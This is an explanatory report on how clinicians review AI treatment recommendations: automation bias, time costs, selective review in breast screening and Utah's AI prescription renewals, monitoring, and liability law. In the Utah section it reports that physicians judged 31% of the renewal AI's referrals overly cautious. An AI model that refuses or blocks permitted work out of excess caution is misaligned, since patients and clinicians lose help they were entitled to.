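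Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since the flawed advice had errors in only half the cases, the difference in those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

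Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show this because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done even worse with the flawed advice.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may be due to physicians missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Doctors without AI scored 75% in Everett and colleagues' trial, close to the 73.3% here. The doctors, cases and marking differed, so this comparison proves little, but it shows why a lower score with bad advice doesn't necessarily mean that a doctor would have done better without the AI.

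### What the safeguards cost in time

The table gives a rough estimate of the time each safeguard would add for a doctor who reviews 20 recommendations a day. Only the first row uses measured times.

| Safeguard | Assumption | Extra time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Own view first | 57 to 92 seconds per case, as in Everett and colleagues' trial | 19 to 31 minutes |
| Step-by-step explanation | 126 more words to read than a short answer, at 240 words a minute | About 10 minutes |
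| Traffic light | Two seconds per case, plus two minutes of checking for each of four amber or red lights | About 9 minutes |
| Training | A 20-hour course, spread over 220 working days | 5 to 6 minutes in the first year |

Forming a view first would add less time for simple decisions than it did in that trial, where cases took more than ten minutes each and doctors had to write out their reasoning. A doctor who would have worked out her own plan anyway loses only the time it takes to write it down. An explanation might save time if it spares her from searching the patient's record, though she would need to check any fact her decision depends on.

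On present evidence, asking doctors to form a view before they see the AI's advice adds the most work of these safeguards and is the least likely to stop them accepting bad advice. A hospital might still want it for trainees, who need the practice. The traffic light looks better for routine use, because most of the work it adds is on cases that other AI models rate as doubtful. But the evidence for its benefit comes from one trial with planted errors, and a hospital would need to know how often the light is green when the advice is wrong.

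## When does reviewing AI recommendations save time, and must every one be reviewed?

An AI recommendation saves a clinician time only if she can check it quickly and rarely has to override it. Careful checking can take as much time as the AI saves, so hospitals have a reason to review some recommendations less, or not at all. Less review worked well in a large trial of breast screening, but nobody has run a comparable trial for treatment decisions made with a patient.

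### A simple time account

The clinician first checks the recommendation and then does the rest of the work, which takes longer after an override. Her average time per decision is:

checking time + (share accepted × time after accepting) + (share overridden × time after overriding)

Suppose a decision takes 10 minutes without AI. With AI, checking takes 2.5 minutes, and the remaining work takes 5 minutes after an acceptance and 12 after an override. All these times are invented. If *q* is the share of recommendations she overrides, her average is:

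2.5 + 5(1 − *q*) + 12*q* = 7.5 + 7*q* minutes

The AI saves time only if this average is less than 10 minutes, so *q* must be below 2.5 ÷ 7, or about 36%. If checking takes 4.5 minutes instead, the average is 9.5 + 7*q*, and the limit on *q* falls to about 7%.

| Override rate | Average with 2.5 minutes of checking | Average with 4.5 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
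| 5% | 7.9 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| 20% | 8.9 minutes | 10.9 minutes |
| 50% | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |

Checking for two more minutes adds as much time as raising the override rate by 29 percentage points. If checking took 5 minutes, the AI would save no time even if the doctor accepted every recommendation.

Partial acceptance complicates the calculation. Suppose doctors fully accepted, partly accepted and ignored advice as often as the Kenyan clinical officers did with red alerts. With the shorter checking time and the same invented times for full acceptance and override, the AI would save time only if the work after a partial acceptance took less than about six and a half minutes. That extra work may be one reason advice tools have barely changed the length of visits in working clinics.

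Hospitals can also unintentionally make reviewing AI recommendations take longer. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI output "verification work". When software flags a patient as high risk, a clinician who already knows this often still has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees. If the hospital uses several AI tools from different companies, she may have to repeat this for the same patient or decide between tools that contradict each other.

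Modi's perspective article mainly advises deciding which existing tasks a tool will replace before installing it. The article doesn't measure any of these times, but its advice follows from the time account. A doctor who checks the AI's risk score and still fills in the same risk form spends 2.5 minutes more than before.

### Faster checking lets more errors through

Doctors could save more time by checking faster, but they would miss more errors. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A doctor who catches 90% of them lets five through, while one who catches half lets 25 through. Catching only half is plausible, since clinicians in several experiments followed between a quarter and a half of the bad advice they received.

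The next table assumes that 4.5 minutes of checking catches 90% of errors, that 2.5 minutes catches half, and that the doctor overrides only the errors she catches.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Careful checking | Quick checking |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 45 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 25 |
| Average time per decision | 9.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Time saved compared with no AI | 3 hours | 39 hours |

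Quick checking saves about 36 more hours but lets 20 more errors through, which is about an hour and three-quarters saved per additional error. That might be reasonable if the error is a slightly early blood test, but it would be terrible if the error is advising a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar makes it dangerous.

Doctors also make mistakes without AI. If they would get 30 of these 1,000 decisions wrong on their own, even quick checking would leave patients slightly safer, and careful checking would leave them much safer. A hospital needs to know its doctors' error rate without AI before it can say whether 25 missed errors is too many.

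In shared decisions, careful checking saves time only if few patients turn down a sound recommendation. If checking takes 4.5 minutes, the doctor breaks even at about 71 overrides in 1,000. Of these, 45 correct errors, which leaves 26 for patients who want something other than a sound recommendation, like the woman with the arthritic knee who was caring for her husband. With more than 26 such patients, the doctor would be quicker without the AI.

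### Checking fewer recommendations

A hospital could use selective review, in which clinicians check some AI recommendations carefully instead of checking all of them quickly. The recommendations to check are chosen by risk, uncertainty or sampling.

Suppose software flags the 200 of 1,000 recommendations that seem most likely to be wrong. A doctor who spends 4.5 minutes checking each of these needs 15 hours, and the other 800 take effect unchecked. Checking all 1,000 would take 75 hours at this careful pace, or about 42 hours at the quick one.

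| How well the software sorts the 50 errors | Errors the doctor catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 40 are among the 200 she checks | 36 | 14 |
| 10 are among the 200 she checks, as if chosen at random | 9 | 41 |

Checking every recommendation quickly lets 25 errors through. Selective review is faster and safer than this when the software sorts the recommendations well, but much more dangerous when the sorting is random. Selective review is safer only if the software shows the doctor at least 28 of the 50 errors.

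Selective review fails when too many errors are among the cases marked safe, because even a skilled doctor can't catch errors in cases she never sees. The risk is greatest when the same AI makes the recommendation and decides whether anyone should check it, since one misunderstanding can make both wrong.

Radiologists studied whether a person must review every case well before the current AI systems. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, describes an AI that removed mammograms with a low probability of cancer before a radiologist saw them. With a cautious setting, it cut the reading work by 17%, but it also removed 1% of the examinations with cancer. Balta and colleagues instead gave low-scoring scans to one radiologist rather than two. The workload fell by 32.6%, and the readers missed none of the cancers that ordinary screening had found. In these studies, having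 at least one radiologist read every scan was safer than letting the AI remove some, and it also saved more work.

### The MASAI breast screening trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial, is the strongest test of reviewing some cases less. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

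In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

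| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading counts come from an earlier analysis by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, who calculated that workload fell by 44.2%. The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

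The reduction in readings seems very likely to have saved time. A radiologist may take longer over a scan that the software has marked, but each reading would have had to take about 79% longer to cancel the saving.

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They show how often screening cleared women who were later found to have cancer, which is how selective review would fail. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group.

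That is 12% fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that limit. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers did not test these differences statistically. The evidence for higher sensitivity is firmer, because that difference was statistically significant and held for invasive cancers, the ones that can spread.

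Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. In Denmark's national programme, radiologists' workload fell by 33.5% with AI, while they found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports replacing one of two readers with AI, but not both. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by the systematic review, came closer to testing AI without a radiologist. AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range from 7% fewer to 4% more. However, the trial compared readers on the same scans, so no woman had to rely on the AI alone.

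### Why treatment decisions are different

In the MASAI trial, AI saved work because Sweden used two radiologists for each scan and could spare one of them. Korea's screening programme uses only one, so although AI support raised the detection rate by 13.8% in a Korean study in the same systematic review, there was no second reading to remove. An ordinary clinic also has just one doctor deciding with the patient, so no one else will check the AI's recommendation if she doesn't.

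Screening is also unusually repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Software can sort these images into a large group that is probably normal and a small group that needs more attention. A diabetes clinic has no similar group of normal cases, because every patient there needs some decision about treatment.

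Screening researchers can also find out later whether a decision was right, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent. With many treatments, nobody can tell later whether the decision was right, so a hospital that stopped checking some of its AI treatment recommendations would have trouble discovering that it had left the wrong ones unchecked.

A patient's wishes don't affect whether a mammogram shows cancer, but they often decide which treatment is right. The software may be good at spotting recommendations that rest on doubtful blood results, but it can't spot one that is wrong because the patient cares for a husband who needs lifting out of bed. Its sorting of such errors is close to random, which is the dangerous case in the table.

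In a shared decision, skipping the review also saves the doctor only a few minutes, because she has to talk with the patient anyway. Selective review makes more sense for decisions that don't need a conversation or that the doctor and patient have already discussed.

### Withholding unreliable recommendations

An AI could also show nothing when its recommendation is probably unreliable. The doctor then decides as she would have without AI. This is safer than letting a doubtful recommendation take effect unchecked, and can save time.

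With the original invented times, a decision takes 10 minutes without AI, 7.5 if the doctor accepts the AI's recommendation, and 14.5 if she overrides it. Withholding a recommendation therefore saves 4.5 minutes if she would have overridden it and wastes 2.5 if she would have accepted it. The AI should withhold its recommendation whenever the chance of an override is above 36%. This is the same limit as before, but applied to each case instead of the average.

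Suppose the doctor would override 10% of the recommendations in 70 straightforward cases and 60% in 30 difficult ones. The work takes 925 minutes if she sees all 100 recommendations, but 874 if she sees only those for the straightforward cases, because she spends no time on advice she would probably reject. Fewer interruptions may also help. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more frequent alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate.

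It is hard to know which recommendations to withhold. A system that withheld recommendations when the AI's confidence was low would still show some mistakes made with high confidence, and doctors might trust these more, assuming the software had filtered out anything doubtful. Doctors would also get no help with the hard cases, where some of the doctors in the Shared CAIRE simulations most wanted it.

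### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing selective review on real patients, for a decision they have already made with a clinician. In January 2026, the state agreed to relax some licensing rules for 12 months so that Doctronic, an AI health company, could automatically renew existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

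Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process for renewing prescriptions with AI. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that an AI approved the renewal and can refer it to one of the company's physicians.

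The amount of review is supposed to fall as the pilot goes on.

| Phase | What physicians review |
|---|---|
| One: the first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two: the next 1,000 patients | Every decision afterwards, or a 10% sample; accounts differ |
| Three | A random sample |

Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes phase two as a review of every decision, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the 10% sample. If 1,000 patients each made one request, clinicians would review 1,000 decisions under the first description and 100 under the second.

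Neither arrangement protects a patient from an error the way phase one does, because she may already have the drug when the physician reviews her case. Sampling mainly helps estimate how often errors occur, and a small sample can miss a serious problem. If ten of 1,000 renewals were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of the AI's referrals for clinical reasons were overly cautious.

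For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore approve 720, including about 22 that neither physician found appropriate on the information available. Even if no one reviewed the approvals, physicians would still have to handle the other 280, more than a quarter of the original work. Adam Oskowitz, co-chief executive of Doctronic, said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would reduce referrals but also move borderline cases into the group that physicians may eventually stop checking.

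The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Finding no serious harm among all 250 patients in phase one would be reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as 12 in 1,000.

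Seven months after it started, the pilot was still in phase one. Physicians were approving every renewal, so the programme had not yet tested whether reviewing fewer is safe.

#### Is a renewal routine paperwork?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disputes the state's and Doctronic's description of renewals as routine administrative work. In April it called for the programme's immediate suspension, arguing that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

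The disagreement matters because the right amount of review depends on the risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, suggests that auditing administrative tasks afterwards may be enough, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand. A renewal can be either kind of task. It is close to administrative for a patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for ten years and has normal blood tests, but for the lorry driver, whose tablets may not be working, it is a chance for somebody to notice the problem. The AI's questions are meant to distinguish between these patients, but the AI relies partly on their answers. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

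Utah expanded the programme in October by approving three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The uses now include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Choosing an acne treatment depends more on the patient's preferences than renewing a tablet she already takes, so good results for renewals would not show that these pilots are safe with less review.

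### Learning from overrides

If an AI learned from its overrides, its recommendations might improve, and doctors would then override fewer of them. In the hypothetical example where checking is quick, reducing the override rate from 30% to 15% would save about a minute per decision. But only some overrides mean the recommendation was bad. Singh and colleagues divide overrides into five types.

| Reason for the override | Example | What should change |
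|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient isn't taking her medicine, and the record doesn't mention it | The data the AI receives |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects a heart failure drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The recommendation |
| Workflow | There is no time to discuss the drug today | Nothing |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The AI's information about local rules |
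| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug | Training or support for the clinician |

An AI that treated all five as disapproval could make worse recommendations. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override a recommendation for an effective heart failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. The AI would treat these overrides as evidence that the drug was a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". The override rate would fall and clinicians would save time, but patients would lose a treatment that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%.

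Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers her own plan to the AI's is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β*d*))

Here *d* is how much better her plan really is, and β is larger for more skilled clinicians. Suppose β is 3 for a heart specialist and 0.5 for a newly qualified nurse practitioner. If the alternative is better by one unit, the specialist chooses it 95% of the time and the nurse practitioner 62%. If it is worse by one unit, the specialist chooses it 5% of the time and the nurse practitioner 38%. An override by the specialist is therefore much stronger evidence against the recommendation than one by the nurse practitioner.

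The software can't directly observe skill or the type of override, so it has to infer both from patterns of behaviour and patients' later outcomes. This could take years of data, because a patient's health depends on much besides one decision. Singh and colleagues work for a company developing such a system and have not yet reported whether the model's predictions hold.

The records may also be misleading. Some clinicians may accept advice they doubt to avoid explaining an override, and Modi notes that hospitals can add to this pressure by tracking override rates. An AI trained on those decisions would be trained as if the clinicians had agreed with the advice.

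### Monitoring after installation

An AI can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because patients, equipment and treatments change. A hospital that reviews fewer recommendations is less likely to notice the drop in accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends continuing to track accuracy, results for different groups of patients, and override rates.

Published accounts rarely describe such monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of AI already in clinical use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software afterwards. Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes once the software goes live goes too far, since 12 studies is a small sample and some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that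 the studies didn't mention. Still, a hospital would find few tested models to copy. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found limited direct evidence on monitoring, most of it from radiology.

Under selective review, monitoring must include a random sample of the cases the software marked safe. If doctors examine only the cases it flags, they will not learn how many errors it missed.

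The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose 5% of the unchecked recommendations are wrong, and a doctor reviews a sample of 100 every month, which takes seven and a half hours at 4.5 minutes each. If the hospital investigates whenever she finds ten or more errors, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if the error rate doubled to 10%, she would find ten or more in only about 55% of months, so the problem could easily last for two or three months before anyone investigated. Doubling the sample would catch it sooner but take another seven and a half hours a month, which the hospital should subtract from the time selective review saves.

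## Who is responsible for the decision, and does that responsibility add work?

A patient can blame a clinician for accepting an AI recommendation that proves wrong or for overriding one that proves right. The clinician may try to protect herself by checking more, writing longer notes and explaining more. Doctors and lawyers have described this extra work in detail, but mostly from hypothetical cases, and they have measured very little of it.

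### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones and glands, who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. She judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

Suppose an AI flags possible cancer in what a doctor believes is a cyst. Without the AI, she would probably have recorded the cyst and done nothing further. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If she overrides it and the AI is right, treatment starts late and she may be liable for the delay.

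Every override adds work, including the correct ones. Suppose she overrides 100 warnings like this one, five of the lumps are cancer, and each override takes six minutes to explain and record. She spends ten hours on overrides, nine and a half of them on patients without cancer. Ordering a biopsy for all 100 would save her most of that time and probably find the five cancers, but her colleagues would have to do 95 unnecessary biopsies.

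### What an English court would ask

In English law, a doctor is not negligent just because her decision turned out badly. Berz (2026) explains the test for negligence in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under the Bolam case of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The Bolitho case of 1997 added that this opinion must have a logical basis. A patient therefore can't win simply by showing that the AI was right and the doctor was wrong.

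Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, even from a system that is more accurate than the average doctor. This doctor may be better than average, or this patient may be unlike those in the AI's data. In her view, a duty to follow the advice could arise only if three conditions are met:

- The hospital is using the tool lawfully and for its intended purpose.
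- A body such as NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice for a reason specific to the patient or because of a known limitation of the tool. The surgeon whose patient refused a knee replacement so that she could look after her husband would have such a reason, but a vague dislike of AI would not justify overriding an endorsed tool.

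Following an endorsed tool would normally count as reasonable practice. But a doctor could still be negligent if she followed it blindly when the patient's symptoms suggested a different decision, or used it for a kind of case it was not designed for.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, also recognises both risks in its draft statement on AI. Under the draft, according to the law firm CMS's *UKJT consultation*, professionals would probably breach their duty if they chose or oversaw an AI system poorly. They could also breach it by not using AI when a reasonable professional would have used it.

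It is uncertain how courts will apply these principles to medical AI. The lawyer Phillips (2026) points out in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that there is no body of case law on the subject, so doctors, hospitals and manufacturers don't yet know what standard they have to meet.

#### Records of acceptances as well as overrides

Good records could matter a great deal in court. Berz cites a claim in which the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. She thinks a court could do the same if a hospital failed to keep required records of an AI's advice.

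She wants the record to show what the AI recommended and how the doctor weighed it, whether the doctor accepted, modified or rejected the advice. This would be a change for hospitals whose software asks for a reason only after an override. If a doctor receives 20 recommendations a day, overrides four and takes 30 seconds to type each reason, the typing takes two minutes a day. Giving a reason for all 20 would take ten minutes. Software can save the AI's output automatically, but doctors have to enter their own reasoning. They might paste the same sentence into every note, which would take little time but be poor evidence of careful thought.

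#### How mock jurors judge doctors

Two American experiments suggest that the public judges doctors more harshly for some overrides. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked roughly 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted the AI's advice more favourably than those who rejected it when the AI had recommended standard care, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not protect the doctor in the same way.

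In a later experiment, published in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. In a case about bleeding in the brain, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleeding, compared with a little over half if the radiologist had worked without AI. When an AI had spotted the bleeding, fewer participants sided with the patient if they were told how often the AI raised false alarms.

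The thyroid specialist therefore has some reason to worry about overriding a correct warning, at least in the United States. In England, judges normally decide negligence claims without a jury, after hearing expert evidence about what other doctors would have done. The participants also read short summaries instead of sitting through a trial. Still, the effect of the false alarm rate suggests that a hospital could help its doctors by keeping accurate records of how often its AI is wrong.

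### Why the clinician is the easiest person to sue

A patient harmed by a bad AI recommendation could in principle claim against the company that made the software, but Lawton and colleagues argued in 2024 that most patients would find it easier to claim against the clinician and her employer.

Britain's main product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, imposes strict liability, which means the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was not careless. But Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and software sold on its own appears to fall outside it. If the software comes as part of a device, the patient still has to identify the defect and prove it, which may require expensive experts. Courts judge the product as it was when the maker supplied it, so a defect introduced by a later update may not count. The maker can also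 argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

A negligence claim against the doctor is more familiar and usually needs less evidence. Her employer is legally responsible for her negligence at work, so the patient can expect somebody to be able to pay. The doctor can therefore become a "liability sink" for a system she didn't design and may not understand.

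The clinician may not pay the compensation herself; for an NHS hospital doctor, the health service normally does. But the claim depends on a finding that she was at fault, which can distress her and damage her reputation. Lawton and colleagues cite research in which clinicians involved in safety incidents developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They expect these effects to be worse with AI, because a doctor who can't find out why the system failed can learn little from the experience.

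A clinician who loses a case can ask the software company to contribute to the compensation, but she must first show that the company is liable too. The company's contract may rule out a contribution. The Medical Protection Society told an Irish consultation that clauses limiting or excluding an AI supplier's responsibility are a significant problem in practice (Law Society of Ireland, *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance*, 2026).

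### Proposals to share liability

The Medical Protection Society wants the UK government to make AI systems subject to strict product liability. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system processes her blood test results and wrongly recommends a higher dose, and her GP follows the recommendation. A week later she is in intensive care with severe bleeding.

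Medical Protection thinks the GP and the AI's developer should both be liable. The GP would still have prescribed the drug and been expected to consider whether the patient's illness had affected her blood. Strict liability would change who pays and might make the GP less anxious, but the GP would still need to check the dose.

The European Union has already moved in this direction. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes three important changes:

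- Software counts as a product, including AI sold without any hardware.
- Makers can be liable for unsafe updates and for changes in an AI that continues to learn.
- Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if this is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

Companies can't use contracts to escape this liability. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland too, because of the region's post-Brexit arrangements. A patient in Belfast could then have a much easier claim against a software company than a patient in Liverpool whose doctor used the same program.

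Medical Protection argues that reform would encourage companies to design safer tools and doctors to use them. These predictions are reasonable, but Medical Protection has an interest in the outcome because it supports its members when patients bring claims. The two cases in its report are invented, and it acknowledges that it may take years to learn how many claims AI will cause.

Phillips defends negligence law as more flexible. A court could find that a hospital bought or monitored an AI system carelessly and that the manufacturer exaggerated its accuracy, and divide the blame between them. Medical Protection isn't asking for all the blame to fall on the manufacturer, which seems less fair than dividing it. A patient could have a strict liability claim against the company for the defect and a negligence claim against anyone who used the system carelessly.

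The government has not committed to reform. In June, the health department said it would review the recommendations, according to Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors*. It also said that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on AI liability. Clear guidance on what to record could save doctors time even if the law stays the same, because they would not have to guess what a court might want.

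### Can software take responsibility?

Parsons and Rodman, two American physicians, argue in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that a clinician should remain accountable however good the AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their argument, which starts by distinguishing a diagnosis, which can be correct or incorrect, from a plan of care, which depends on the risks the patient is willing to accept. In their view, good care often means departing from the standard answer, and someone has to be accountable for doing so.

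Parsons and Rodman argue that a doctor who is accountable for the result weighs the options differently from a system that has nothing at stake. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers how to preserve their relationship if things go badly. An AI can't take responsibility for the outcome, although it can give her better information.

The opposing view starts from the AI's accuracy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than doctors using the same AI. If the doctor makes the result worse, her review wastes time and may harm the patient. But the article acknowledges that these studies don't cover all of clinical practice. Although they are strong evidence about diagnosing written cases, they are weak evidence about decisions such as whether a woman should have a knee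 operation while her husband needs care.

Others object to relying on a clinician's review because it often protects patients less than it appears to. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the "clinician in the loop" approach assumes busy clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for patients, an assumption that the experiments on wrong AI advice do not support. Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a viewpoint that HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises, think that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce the review to a quick approval that reassures people without protecting them.

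These positions differ less than they seem to. Parsons and Rodman say that accountability is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who signs an AI's plan with no time to think about it would be liable for it but not accountable in their sense. A doctor can also be accountable for choosing a treatment with the patient while the manufacturer remains responsible for a fault in the software.

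Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions that would give a doctor real control. The conditions, which come from an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, are knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Time is the hardest of these to reconcile with a promise to reduce workload. If a hospital cuts appointments from 15 minutes to ten because of an AI tool, it may remove the time the doctor was supposed to spend reviewing the tool's output.

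### What current rules require

Most of the rules on human oversight apply to software companies and hospitals. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical tools.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system's maker | A design that lets people understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices; 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
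| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital or practice using it | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months | The same dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever makes the decision | Limits on decisions made solely by automated means | Already in force |
| US law on decision support software | The software's maker | A way for clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, if the software is to avoid regulation as a device | Already in force |

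In June, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues published advice for hospitals in *The EU AI Act* (2026), expecting the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties in July. The later of the two new dates applies to AI in medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

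Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "the necessary support" for overseers could reasonably include it. The article also puts the duty on the hospital, not on its doctors. In practice, the hospital will comply by giving its staff more to do, such as attending training, monitoring the system and reporting problems. Dennstädt and colleagues call the administrative burden substantial and cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The European Union has since softened a separate duty on training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

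The duties may never apply to most medical AI. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a European Commission proposal to exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could restore some of them later. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee voted on the wider reform of medical device law on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the reform.

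American law encourages human review by exempting some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images, such as the thyroid tool, isn't exempt. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, so more accept-or-override tools may reach clinics without the agency's review. Their makers have to show the reasoning behind the recommendations, but the rules don't ensure that doctors have time to read it.

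### The Article 22 paradox

A patient's right to an explanation can be weaker when a human makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person. People subject to such decisions also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

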